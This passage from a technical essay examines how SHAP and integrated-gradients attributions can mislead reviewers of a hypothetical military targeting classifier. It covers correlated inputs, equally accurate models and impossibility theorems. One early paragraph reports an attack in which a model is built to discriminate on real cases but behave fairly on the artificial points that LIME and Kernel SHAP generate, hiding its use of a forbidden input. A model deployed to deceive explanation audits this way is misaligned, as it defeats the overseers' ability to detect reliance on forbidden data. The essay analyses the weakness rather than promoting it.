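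Some combinations are impossible, not just rare. Rozenfeld gives the example of a dataset that records a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence, where random fill-ins produce licensed drivers under 16. Similarly, with call records, if the software keeps one phone's thirty contacts but takes its call and message counts from a phone with no calls or messages, it creates a phone that has contacts but has never been in touch with anyone. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, credit Frye and colleagues with the objection that interventional SHAP evaluates the classifier on "impossible data points".

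Scoring unrealistic combinations of values does no harm with the intercepts-only rule, since the formula gives I whatever the other values are. A classifier learned from data is different, because training does not fix its output for kinds of people missing from the data. Suppose a second classifier also returns I, except that it returns 0 when the intercept value exceeds the movement value by 1.8 or more. Only about one adult in 35,000 meets that condition, so the two classifiers are nearly indistinguishable on the district's records. Single-baseline SHAP, with the average adult as the baseline, uses the score of a person with 2 on intercepts and 0 on the rest, for whom the first classifier returns 2 and the second returns 0. In the second classifier, intercepts raise the score only once the movement value is also in place, so the attributions are 1, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 0 and 0. Conditional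 SHAP almost never uses such records and gives 0.77, 0.62 and 0.62 for both classifiers.

A developer of targeting software could exploit this to hide the software's reliance on a forbidden input. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones that LIME and Kernel SHAP generate, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

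In defence of the interventional rule, its chart is accurate about the program, which does return 0 for that odd record. But that behaviour applies to about three adults in 100,000, and the reviewer is deciding about one of the others. Rozenfeld, who prefers the interventional rule, treats the problem as a practical one of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which engineers can often reduce.

### Estimating the conditional values

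The conditional rule avoids combinations of inputs that no real person could have, but for every group of revealed inputs it requires the distribution of the hidden ones among people with those values. In the fictional district, that distribution can be calculated from a bell curve with known correlations. Real engineers have to estimate it from a finite set of records.

The most literal method is to search the records for people who match the man on the revealed inputs and average their scores. Sundararajan and Najmi show how badly this can fail. If each input has many decimal places, probably nobody else has exactly the man's intercept, movement or contact value. Once the calculation reveals any one input, he is the only match, and the expected score jumps to 2. The first input revealed therefore gets all the credit, and since each comes first in a third of the orders, all three receive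 0.67. The intercepts-only rule and the averaging rule both give this result, so the chart would no longer depend on which inputs the classifier uses.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the problem in a real dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten inputs each. Their linear model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement to predict the progress of the disease. The conditional method also gave credit to the other seven inputs, and after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, it gave all ten identical attributions. Counting patients as matches when they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other removed this extreme result, but the two settings gave different attributions, and Sundararajan and Najmi saw no clear way to choose between them.

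Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, developed better estimators by changing how Kernel SHAP fills in hidden values. The first method assumes that all inputs jointly follow a bell curve, as in the calculation for the man above. The second keeps the actual spread of each input and assumes a bell-curve pattern only for the links between them. The third weights the training cases by how closely they match the known values. It worked well when few inputs were known but badly when many were, because close matches become scarce. They therefore also tried combining methods, using weighted cases for up to three known inputs and one of the other two methods for more.

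They tested these on simulated data, where they could compute the exact conditional values. In a test with three bell-curve inputs, all equally correlated, as in the fictional district, ordinary Kernel SHAP did worse than every new estimator once the correlation passed 0.05. In a harder test, with ten skewed inputs and a model whose output changed in steps, the average error per attribution was 1.182 for ordinary Kernel SHAP and 0.199 for the best combination. Tree SHAP, which was supposed to handle dependent inputs better, had an error of 1.181.

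Aas and colleagues measured these errors against the conditional values, which they took as the truth. The test shows that ordinary Kernel SHAP estimates conditional SHAP poorly when inputs are correlated, but it cannot show that conditional SHAP is the right thing to estimate. A supporter of the interventional rule would regard most of that 1.182 as a legitimate difference between two quantities, not as error.

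They then tested a real model that predicted mortgage default from 28 measures of customers' account activity. For one of the two customers they present, the same group of inputs raised the predicted risk the most according to the best new estimator and lowered it the most according to ordinary Kernel SHAP. Reviewers given different charts would have drawn opposite conclusions about whether that group counted against the customer. Nobody knows the exact values in that case, so the preference for the new estimator rests on the simulations.

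Better estimates also take computing time. For 1,000 genes, Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a laptop to estimate the conditional values of a linear model, the easiest kind, and they had to assume a normal distribution. Skynet's 80 features would probably be harder, though there are fewer of them, because a random forest has no formula for these values like the one for a linear model.

### Why integrated gradients has the first problem too

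Integrated gradients never fills in a hidden input. Under the intercepts-only rule, the slope for movement is 0 everywhere, so integrated gradients gives 2, 0 and 0 at any correlation, as interventional SHAP does.

In the fictional example, the path causes no problem because the three inputs are equal at every point on it, as they nearly are for real people. Integrated gradients would therefore still give 2, 0 and 0 for the second classifier above, which behaves abnormally only when intercepts and movement differ.

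The slope for intercepts is how much the score would change if the intercept value moved and the others did not. The training data contain little evidence about this, because intercept values vary by only about 0.38 among adults who share the same movement and contact values. A network that had learned the score 2I − M instead of I would also give the man 2, and across the district the two scores would typically differ by only 0.45. If the inputs were independent, the typical difference would be 1.41, which a developer would be much more likely to notice. For the network that learned 2I − M, integrated gradients would attribute 4 to the man's intercepts, −2 to his movements and 0 to his contacts, so a reviewer would read that his movements counted in his favour.

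The baseline is a further choice, and correlation restricts which baselines make sense. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a score that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. From a baseline of 0 and 0, integrated gradients gives each input half the score. From a baseline of 1 and 0, it gives the second input everything, because only that input changes along the path. Both answers are correct for their baselines. But if the two inputs always take the same value in real data, the second baseline describes a person who cannot exist, and part of the path from it passes through cases the model was not trained on. Sarpong and Commey also cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline reversed the sign of most inputs' attributions for the same model and case.

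Sarpong and Commey count this as a defect only if the researcher fails to name the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. Averaging over baselines drawn from real people keeps both ends of every path inside the data. The middle of a path can still fall outside the data if the population forms separate clusters, as it might if fighters were unlike everyone else.

### Tests on survey, loan and gene data

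Chen and colleagues argued that the choice between the two versions of SHAP depends on the user's purpose, and supported this with three examples on real or partly real data.

The first used 25,535 people from a US health survey between 1999 and 2014. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no importance. Conditional SHAP gave it a visible share, because it is correlated with the inputs that the model did use, and reduced the shares of those inputs. The same effect produced the 62% in the fictional example. Chen and colleagues suggest that if a developer removes a sensitive input but other inputs carry the same information, conditional SHAP will expose the substitution. They add that an ordinary analysis of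 correlations can do the same.

In the second example, a bank uses a model to refuse loans, and applicants want to know what to change. The researchers trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by one version of SHAP or the other, then reset up to ten of them, one at a time, to the population average and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum, so resetting an input to its average changes them by exactly that input's interventional attribution. The test confirms that the interventional values describe the model, as intended, but it does not show that a real applicant could change one input without changing the correlated ones.

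The third example tested how well explanations identify the genes that affect an outcome, rather than the genes a model uses. The researchers took gene-activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP also gave credit to genes that the model had left out in favour of a near-duplicate. The simulated response was a simple sum of many genes, and real biology may be more complicated.

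When the researchers replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated inputs, ordinary interventional SHAP found about as many of the genes as the conditional values had. Training the new model took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours. So either the model or the explanation method can spread credit over correlated inputs, and a reader cannot tell from the chart which one did.

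A reviewer needs the interventional values to find out whether the classifier relied on a source that a court or a commander has ruled out. An intelligence officer deciding which collection stream to invest in is closer to the biologist and might prefer the conditional values. A commander can't use either version to determine whether the sources corroborate each other, since neither reflects how the service collected them.

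Chen and colleagues also suggest avoiding the choice between the two versions of SHAP by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the versions agree. This is possible in the fictional example because the average of the three inputs is uncorrelated with the amount by which the intercept value exceeds that average, and the two add up to I. The man's average is 2 and his excess is 0, so both versions would give the whole score to what the three sources share and nothing to what is peculiar to the intercepts. That is arguably the most honest account of his case, but the chart would have no bar for any individual source.

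### The dispute over which rule is right

Aas and colleagues followed Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of SHAP and tried to correct the interventional shortcut. They argued that v(S) should be the best prediction of the score from the known inputs. The conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest average squared error.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the definition was wrong and the shortcut was correct. Their example has two inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with the same probability, and a model that returns the first. When both inputs are 1, the score is half a point above average, and conditional SHAP gives each input a quarter point, although the model ignores the second.

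Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between a person's real properties and the numbers that enter the program. In the world, a man's movements and his calls have common causes. Inside the program, an engineer can set the movement field to 0 and leave the intercept field alone, and the only causal fact that matters is that the inputs determine the output. Setting an input by hand breaks its link with the others, so the hidden inputs should be averaged over the whole population. The hidden inputs stay correlated with each other, so the software should draw them together from the same person. Janzing and colleagues therefore warned against "improving" SHAP as Aas and colleagues had.

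Sundararajan and Najmi had already raised the same objection with an example from fairness. Suppose a regulator forbids a model to use some input, and the model doesn't use it. Conditional SHAP may still give that input a large attribution, and an auditor would then wrongly accuse the developer of using it. In a targeting system, the forbidden input might be the village a man comes from. Chen and colleagues would reply that the large attribution is a useful warning, because movement data may reveal the village anyway. The attribution is misleading as an account of what the program read, but fair as a warning about what it could infer.

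These two critics of the conditional rule disagree about another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, in which the score is the sum of two independent inputs. Each input is either 1 or 2, and one is 2 less often than the other. For a person with 2 on both, SHAP gives more credit to the input that is less often 2. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry and prefer the single-baseline version. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable because, in their view, the more unusual value contributes more to an unusual score.

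Frye and colleagues defended the conditional rule because the interventional rule can evaluate the model on combinations of inputs unlike those in the data. Chen and colleagues report that Frye's group modelled the hidden inputs with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records. Frye also worked on a version of SHAP that uses causal knowledge by placing causes before their effects in the ordering.

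Rozenfeld used that causal version to argue against the conditional rule. Suppose the intercepts-only score is charted with only intercepts and movement. If a man's communications caused his movements, intercepts would always go first and the attributions would be 2 for intercepts and 0 for movement. If his movements caused his communications, movement would go first and the attributions would be 0.2 and 1.8. The averages are 1.1 and 0.9, the same as the conditional result. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP turns a correlation into causal links in both directions and then averages them. In the fictional district, neither link need exist, because a single phone can produce both readings. This is a strong argument against reading the bars as causes, but a weaker one against Aas and colleagues, who proposed the conditional expectation as a prediction and don't need a causal reading of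 it.

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion from the conflict. They argued that these explanations "fail to serve their desired purpose in general", partly because their mathematical properties are not those people expect of an explanation, and advised against using them except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues answered that having two versions is not a critical flaw, provided that each is used for its own question. This answer works for a loan applicant who deals with one program, but it works less well in a targeting cell, where a software engineer chooses the version, a reviewer has the question, and the chart may be labeled only "SHAP". Kumar and colleagues had also objected that bringing in causal knowledge adds complexity. Rozenfeld replied that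 causal knowledge is still needed when it is left out, since the method then relies on its own assumptions.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) call a Shapley value reported without its rule for hidden inputs "an underdetermined quantity", and argue that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if both use the same rule, baseline and path. On this view, the man's 2, 0, 0 and 0.77, 0.62, 0.62 do not contradict each other, and it is a mistake to ask which is the true SHAP value. For tabular data, they still suggest reporting interventional Tree SHAP by default, and also discussing the conditional version when the correlation is built into the data, as when one column is a function of another. Inputs computed from a single handset's call records come close to that description, so a reviewer in such a case would need both sets of numbers.

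## Would an equally accurate model name a different source?

The same training records could have produced another classifier that predicts about as well but relies on a different source. If a chart attributes a score mainly to intercepts, that may therefore reflect chance in how the classifier was trained.

### Two weights that a regression cannot separate

Linear regression shows the problem most simply. Suppose the developers want to predict the rating that analysts gave to past cases. Unknown to them, that rating is the average of the intercept and movement values plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Contacts play no part here. The developers estimate the two weights from n past cases. If the inputs have a correlation of ρ, the estimates have roughly these variances:

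variance of (weight on I + weight on M) = 2 / (n(1 + ρ))

variance of (weight on I − weight on M) = 2 / (n(1 − ρ))

As the correlation rises, the sum becomes slightly easier to estimate and the difference much harder. Compared with independent inputs, the variance of the estimated difference is ten times larger at a correlation of 0.9 and a hundred times larger at 0.99, so the developers would need ten or a hundred times as many cases for the same precision. Only people whose intercept and movement values differ provide information about how to divide the weight, and in the fictional district the two values typically differ by only 0.45.

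With 200 past cases, 95 regressions in 100 would give weights that sum to between 0.86 and 1.14. The man's score is twice that sum, so it would fall between 1.7 and 2.3. The weight on intercepts alone would range from 0.18 to 0.82, so his interventional attribution to intercepts would range from 0.4 to 1.6. The intercepts' share of the score could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to about four fifths, even though the score itself hardly changes.

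### The set of equally accurate models

More records would narrow these ranges, but developers don't always end up with the best possible weights. The average of the two inputs has an expected squared error of 1.00. The intercepts-only rule and a movement-only rule that sets the score equal to M both have an expected squared error of 1.05, so no amount of test data would favour one over the other. Both rules give the man a 2, but interventional SHAP and integrated gradients attribute the whole score to intercepts under the first rule and to movement under the second.

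Even the averaging rule's slight advantage would be hard to detect. On 100 test cases, the measured advantage would average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.045, so the intercepts-only rule would look better about 13% of the time.

A Rashomon set is a collection of models that predict about equally well, named after an effect that Leo Breiman described in 2001. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici formalised the idea in 2019 as all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best, and found that an input's importance can vary widely across the set. The table below shows this variation in the fictional example. It covers every rule whose error is at most 5% above the best and whose weights on I and M add up to 1, so each rule gives the man a score of 2.

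| Correlation between I and M | Weight on intercepts | Attribution to the man's intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.68 to 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.99 | −1.08 to 2.08 | −2.16 to 4.16 |

At a correlation of 0.99, some acceptable rules would produce a chart showing the man's calls counting strongly in his favour. The ranges of attributions depend on the tolerance, which is a matter of judgement. At a correlation of 0.9, if a developer accepted an error only 1% above the lowest, the attributions would range from 0.55 to 1.45.

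Equally accurate classifiers can also classify the same person differently. About four in ten of the adults who score above 2 under the intercepts-only rule would score below 2 under the movement-only rule. The man under review gets the same score under both rules only because his two values are equal.

### How training settles on one source

Some training methods tend to concentrate on one of several similar inputs. The Lasso regression that Chen and colleagues used on gene data does so by design. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report that gradient boosting, a popular method that builds a series of decision trees, can do so by accident.

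Each tree in a boosted model is fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. Each split uses one input, and if two inputs carry nearly the same signal, a tiny numerical difference determines which one is used. Suppose the first tree splits on intercepts. That removes part of the signal that intercepts and movement share, so both become less useful to later trees. Caraker and colleagues argue that the input already used still has a slight advantage in fitting the remaining errors, and that this advantage accumulates over many trees.

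They tested the idea on simulated groups of five equally important inputs with a correlation of 0.9. In a single boosted model, the top input's share of the group's importance kept growing as they added trees. When they averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat. A single model of about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible attributions of any method they tried, so a developer should not expect a bigger model to make attributions more reproducible.

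Random forests train their trees independently, which should spread importance more evenly across similar inputs. Skynet's classifier was a random forest, so it may have been less prone to this effect. The same three researchers derived the random-forest result in a May 2026 companion paper but did not test it, and their formulas can be far off on the size of an effect. For boosting at a correlation of 0.9, the theory predicts that the favoured input gets 5.3 times as many splits as its neighbour. In their runs the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

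### The theorem

The companion paper's main result concerns rankings of inputs by importance. It defines three properties that a user might want:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- A ranking is stable if it stays the same whichever of the equally accurate models the developers happened to train.
- A ranking is decisive if it puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties. (The paper's word is "complete", which has a different meaning in the SHAP literature.)

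The theorem states that if two equally accurate models rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and decisive. Suppose the intercepts-only rule ranks I above M, and the movement-only rule ranks M above I. A decisive ranking must put one input above the other, so suppose it puts I above M. If it is stable, it also puts I above M for the movement-only rule. But to be faithful to that rule, it must put M above I, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies if the ranking puts M above I.

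The logic is sound, and an appendix to the paper acknowledges that it is trivial, since a fixed ranking cannot agree with models that disagree with each other. The argument therefore depends entirely on the premise that such models exist. The paper argues that they must when two inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change how well any model predicts. Every model that favours intercepts then has a counterpart with the two inputs swapped, which favours movement and predicts just as well. If training involves chance and treats both inputs alike, each order occurs half the time.

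Real inputs are rarely that interchangeable, and the theorem concerns only order, not size. With a very large number of records, a regression in the example above would settle close to 0.5 and 0.5. Retraining might still change 0.501 and 0.499 into 0.499 and 0.501, which no reviewer would notice on a chart, whereas a change from 2 and 0 to 0 and 2 matters a great deal. Both count as reversals under the theorem, so its practical importance depends on how large the gaps are and how often they change direction.

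According to the companion paper, Laberge and colleagues had already concluded in 2023 that a ranking drawn from a set of good models is inherently partial, because the models disagree on the order of some pairs of inputs. The paper adds a proof that this is unavoidable, estimates of its size, and a remedy.

The researchers describe themselves as independent, and both papers are preprints, so outside experts may not have reviewed them. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, and it caught two contradictions in their early assumptions. Lean can confirm that conclusions follow from assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real software. AI agents wrote most of the 305 formal proofs in a single session, though a reader can check the central theorem without them.

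The experiments need more caution than the theorem because two tables in the companion paper disagree. When two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and true weights that differ by 0.2, they swap places 48% of the time in one table and 0% in the other. By the first table's figures, the order is stable only when one input matters nearly twice as much as the other, while by the second's, weights of 1.1 and 0.9 are enough. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is unclear how unequal two sources must be before a chart reliably shows which is more important.

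The researchers also claim that conditional SHAP does not solve the problem. Their theorem covers it if the inputs are interchangeable, but their experiment did not test it. They ran what the standard SHAP software calls its interventional mode, which they acknowledge is not the conditional method. In the fictional example, conditional SHAP gives the man 0.77 for intercepts and 0.62 for the unused movement input under the intercepts-only rule, and the reverse under the movement-only rule. The order flips, as the theorem requires, but each attribution changes by only 0.15 points instead of 2. Conditional attributions depend on how the classifier scores realistic people, and equally accurate models largely agree on those scores.

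### How often the order flips

The researchers surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. For each, they trained 20 boosted models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices. They looked at pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 and called a dataset unstable if any such pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. They found 52 unstable datasets (68%). The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

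The 68% figure counts every dataset with at least one unstable pair of inputs, even if both inputs barely affect the predictions. It is therefore weak evidence of how often the leading reason changes. It also comes from benchmark datasets, none of them about targeting. However, the survey probably missed some unstable pairs because it used only 20 models per dataset.

Correlation destabilises a ranking only when the inputs are also similarly important. In a set of 569 breast tumours, a perimeter measurement and an area measurement with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Across all 435 pairs of inputs, 162 were unstable, but each run had used a different set of test cases, and the number fell to 102 when the researchers held the test cases fixed. No pair was unstable in a set of 32,581 LendingClub loans. A borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a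 correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, so their order was stable.

Caraker and colleagues also cite Hwang and colleagues (2026), who found that the result can depend on how researchers measure stability. The sizes of the attributions may barely change between runs while the input in first place changes often. A reviewer who reads only the top line of the chart would then see a new reason for the score, even though the chart as a whole had barely changed.

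Nobody has published such a test on a targeting classifier, but two of the companion paper's simulations come closer to targeting conditions. At a correlation of 0.8, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when positive and negative examples were equal in number, and all 20 were unstable when there were five negatives for every positive. Skynet's analysts trained on a far more lopsided set, six known couriers and a random sample of phones. In a separate simulation at a correlation of 0.9, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. A phone that is switched off or changes hands leaves gaps of this kind.

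### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to train many models and average their SHAP values. In their full procedure, DASH, they vary the training settings, keep the models that predict nearly as well as the best, select up to 30 that use the inputs differently, and average their interventional attributions. On simulated data, simple averaging over models retrained with different random seeds worked almost as well. At a correlation of 0.9, agreement between repeated rankings (where 1 is perfect) was about 0.98 for both kinds of averaging and 0.96 for the usual practice of explaining the single best model. The gain was much larger on the tumour data, where agreement rose from 0.38 for a single model to 0.86 for simple averaging and 0.93 for DASH.

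In the fictional example, if half of 25 or so retrained models behaved like the intercepts-only rule and half like the movement-only rule, the averaged attributions would be about 1 for each source. These averages fairly summarize what the training records support, since the records give no reason to prefer either source.

If two inputs are equally useful, averaging shrinks the gap between them, but chance still determines which one scores higher. The software therefore also needs a rule for declaring a tie. The companion paper divides the average gap by its standard error and treats the inputs as tied if the result is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

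The recommended 25 models may not be enough. For the tumour perimeter and area, the chance of a reversal was 45% with one model, 45% with ten and 30% with 25. It was zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so they probably had no different set of 50 to compare with. Their formula suggests this pair would need about 120.

Averaging over seeds also covers only the models that one training procedure tends to produce. A linear regression gives the same weights whatever the seed, so 25 runs would produce 25 identical charts, and a developer might take that as proof that the division of credit among sources was reliable. Boosted models also give the same result for every seed if the developer switches off random sampling, and the researchers got 50 identical rankings this way. When they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the records, the rankings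 became unstable again.

Averaging also has a drawback for the reviewer, because the averaged chart does not describe the classifier that scored the man. If the army has deployed the intercepts-only rule, bars of 1 and 1 give half the credit to movement, which the rule ignores. For other people, the bars may not add up to the score. A person with 2.2 on intercepts and 1.8 on movement gets a deployed score of 2.2, but the averaged attributions are 1.1 and 0.9, which add up to 2.0.

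### The case for explaining only the deployed model

A developer might reply that other models don't matter to the reviewer, who faces one model with fixed weights and will see the same attributions for the man each time. The companion paper accepts that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking, and that the instability appears only when someone retrains the model, audits it or compares it with another. For debugging a deployed model, the paper recommends showing that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

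The reply is right about what the program read, and an average over 25 other models would obscure that.

The case against the man rests on a pattern that all three sources share, not on the intercepts alone. As the earlier Bayes example showed, his three readings together are barely stronger evidence than any one alone, whichever classifier the army deploys. The deployed model happened to detect the pattern through the intercepts, and Chen and colleagues note more generally that many different models may represent the same real-world process equally well.

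Suppose an allied service trains its own classifier on the same records and gets the movement-only rule. Both services nominate the man, one citing intercepts and the other movement. Each chart is correct about its own classifier. But a commander who sees both could easily conclude that the services reached the same view on separate grounds, when both used the same records and their classifiers happened to rely on different inputs.

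### What a routine update does to the reasons

Developers often update military software and retrain classifiers as new records arrive. Suppose the army replaces the intercepts-only rule with the movement-only rule because the new one did slightly better on the latest test cases. The man's file is unchanged and his score is still 2, but his chart now attributes the whole score to movement. A reviewer who remembers the old chart could reasonably assume that new movement intelligence has come in.

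Most updates would change the chart less than that. In the regression with 200 past cases, a typical model gives the man attributions of about 1.3 and 0.7. If the developers retrained on 200 entirely new cases, the source with the longer bar would change half the time. If they kept the old cases and added 40 new ones, it would change about 13% of the time. His score would move by only about 0.2 with entirely new cases and by less with the 40 added ones, so the usual checks on a new model's predictions would reveal nothing unusual.

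The companion paper reports a simulation of 50 successive updates to a model with inputs correlated at 0.9, with a little random noise added to the data each time. The correlation between the original ranking and the current one fell to 0.65 after 10 updates and 0.18 after 31, then rose to 0.42 by the last update. Real updates bring new cases instead of noise, so these figures show only that small changes can add up.

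A simulation of loan refusals in the same paper is the closest match to a reviewer's situation because it follows individual decisions. The researchers trained 25 models on 10,000 applications, using five correlated measures of income and three unrelated inputs. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model produced the explanation. Salary and bonus swapped places most often. An applicant who asked before and after a model update might be told first to earn a higher salary and then to earn a bigger bonus.

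The change could affect the targeting decision. A reviewer who distrusts intercepts might reject the man as a target in March but approve him in April, when the same score is attributed to movement. It would also complicate any later investigation. Unless the army has kept the March classifier, an investigator who runs the man's file through the current software would get the April reasons and could not reconstruct what the March reviewer saw.

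## Does an attribution tell the reviewer what the score would be without a source?

A reviewer who doubts an intercept wants to know whether the army would still nominate the person if the intercept were wrong. Suppose the army nominates everyone with a target score of 1.8 or more, so the man in the fictional example, who scores 2, is on the list. Suppose also that a translator misheard a call and the man's true intercept value is 0, the district average. A reviewer with an attribution chart might subtract the intercepts' bar from the man's score and check whether the remainder still reaches 1.8.

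Subtracting a source's attribution from the score gives the score without that source if the score is a weighted sum and the attributions come from interventional SHAP or integrated gradients, with the average adult as the baseline. For a person with 2 on every input, the averaging rule gives a score of 2 and intercepts an attribution of 0.67. Subtracting leaves 1.33, which is what the classifier returns when intercepts is 0 and the other inputs stay at 2. The subtraction fails with conditional SHAP. Under the intercepts-only rule, the same person's score is 2 and the intercepts attribution is 0.77, which leaves 1.23, but the classifier returns 0 when intercepts is 0.

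The subtraction also covers only one possible correction to the man's intercept value. People who share his movement and contact values average 1.89 on intercepts, so his true value could well be close to that. If it is, the intercepts-only rule would keep him on the list.

### Three rules with the same chart

A classifier can fuse sources without adding them up. A developer who fears missing a fighter might set the score to the highest of the three values, so that one suspicious source is enough to raise it. A more cautious developer might use the lowest. For the man with 2 on every input, single-baseline SHAP with the average adult as the baseline produces the same chart for both of these rules and the averaging rule.

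| Rule | Attribution to each source | Score if the intercept value were 0 | Nominated at 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the three | 0.67 | 2 | yes |
| Average of the three | 0.67 | 1.33 | no |
| Lowest of the three | 0.67 | 0 | no |

Under the highest-value rule, the first source SHAP reveals raises the score from 0 to 2, and the others add nothing. Under the lowest-value rule, the last source revealed adds the whole 2. Each source comes first in a third of the orders and last in a third, so its average contribution is the same under both rules. The reviewer's question concerns only the orders in which intercepts come last, when the other two values are already in place. In those orders, intercepts add 0, 0.67 or 2, depending on the rule, but averaging over all the orders hides this difference.

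### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is general. They study how a score responds when one input moves within some distance of its actual value and the others stay fixed, which they call counterfactual model behaviour. A user has to decide from the attribution alone between two possible behaviours, for example a score that rises with the input and one that falls.

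Two rates measure how well the user's method works. Sensitivity is how often the user answers "falls" when the score falls, and specificity is how often the user doesn't answer "falls" when the score doesn't fall. Someone who ignores the chart and answers "falls" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which add up to 100%. According to the theorem, no way of reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a total above 100%.

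Completeness has its usual meaning here, but linearity is narrower than in Shapley's theorem. It applies only when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, and it requires each input to receive the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also requires that the input vary continuously around the case and that at least some of the baseline lie outside the range the user asks about. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces further away. Moderately sized neural networks built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, meet that condition.

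The proof builds two models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour. Suppose a classifier uses only intercepts and the baseline is the average adult. Completeness then fixes the attribution to intercepts as the score at I = 2 minus the score at I = 0, regardless of the scores in between. Rule A sets the score equal to I. Rule B rises faster, to 2.5 at I = 1.5, then falls by one point for each further point of I, reaching 2 at I = 2. Both rules give the man a 2 and the average adult a 0, so both produce the chart 2, 0 and 0. If his true intercept value is 1.6, rule A gives him 1.6 and he drops off the list, while rule B gives him 2.4, a higher score than before.

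Two rules can also receive different attributions even though they are identical near the man's value. Rule C matches rule A for every intercept value above 1.5 and outputs 1.5 for every value below that, but its attribution to intercepts is 0.5 instead of 2. When the baseline is a whole population, Bilodeau and colleagues change the model's slope far from the value being explained until the model's average produces whatever attribution they want.

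An input can have an attribution of 0, shown as an empty bar, even when the score depends on it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues still took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the patients' measured survival benefit.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that any way of reading the chart fails for some pair of models, but not that trained classifiers often resemble those models. Rule B is an odd thing for a targeting classifier to learn, and a developer could forbid it by requiring that the score never fall as an input rises. But the highest-value, averaging and lowest-value rules all meet that requirement and still produce the same chart.

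Bilodeau and colleagues also examined an average case, using one-input curves of the form axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of the curves. This result is more worrying because the models are so simple. It still depends on treating random curves as typical, and training does not produce curves at random.

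The theorem holds whether or not the inputs are independent, so it would apply even to a service with three unrelated sources. Correlation makes the problem worse because the training data then contain little evidence about how the score should respond to one input alone, as the score 2I − M showed.

The theorem as stated does not cover some cases that matter in targeting. One is tree ensembles such as Skynet's, whose scores move in steps and cannot contain sloping lines, although a similar construction made of steps would probably work. Another arises when the baseline is a single average adult and the reviewer asks about an intercept value of 0, because the baseline then no longer lies outside the range in question. In that case, the subtraction gives the right answer for a score that adds up separate functions. For example, rules A and B both return 0 at that point. The subtraction can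 still fail when the sources interact, as the highest-value and lowest-value rules show.

Bilodeau and colleagues' results also don't cover conditional SHAP when inputs are correlated. Under the intercepts-only rule, movement's own function is zero, so linearity in this sense requires an attribution of 0, but conditional SHAP gives 0.62. They confirm in an appendix that their results cover only the interventional version. They expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it to future work because it would need a different proof.

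The earlier pair of classifiers, which differ only when the intercept value exceeds the movement value by 1.8 or more, suggests that their claim is right. Conditional SHAP gives the man the same chart for both classifiers, but if his true movement value were 0, one would still return 2 and the other would return 0.

The theorem concerns what a user can learn from methods that have a small set of reasonable properties. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as saying that no method can have all of these properties at once. The theorem applies to a single deployed classifier, whereas Caraker and colleagues' theorem about rankings compares several equally accurate models.

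### Eight datasets, ten networks each

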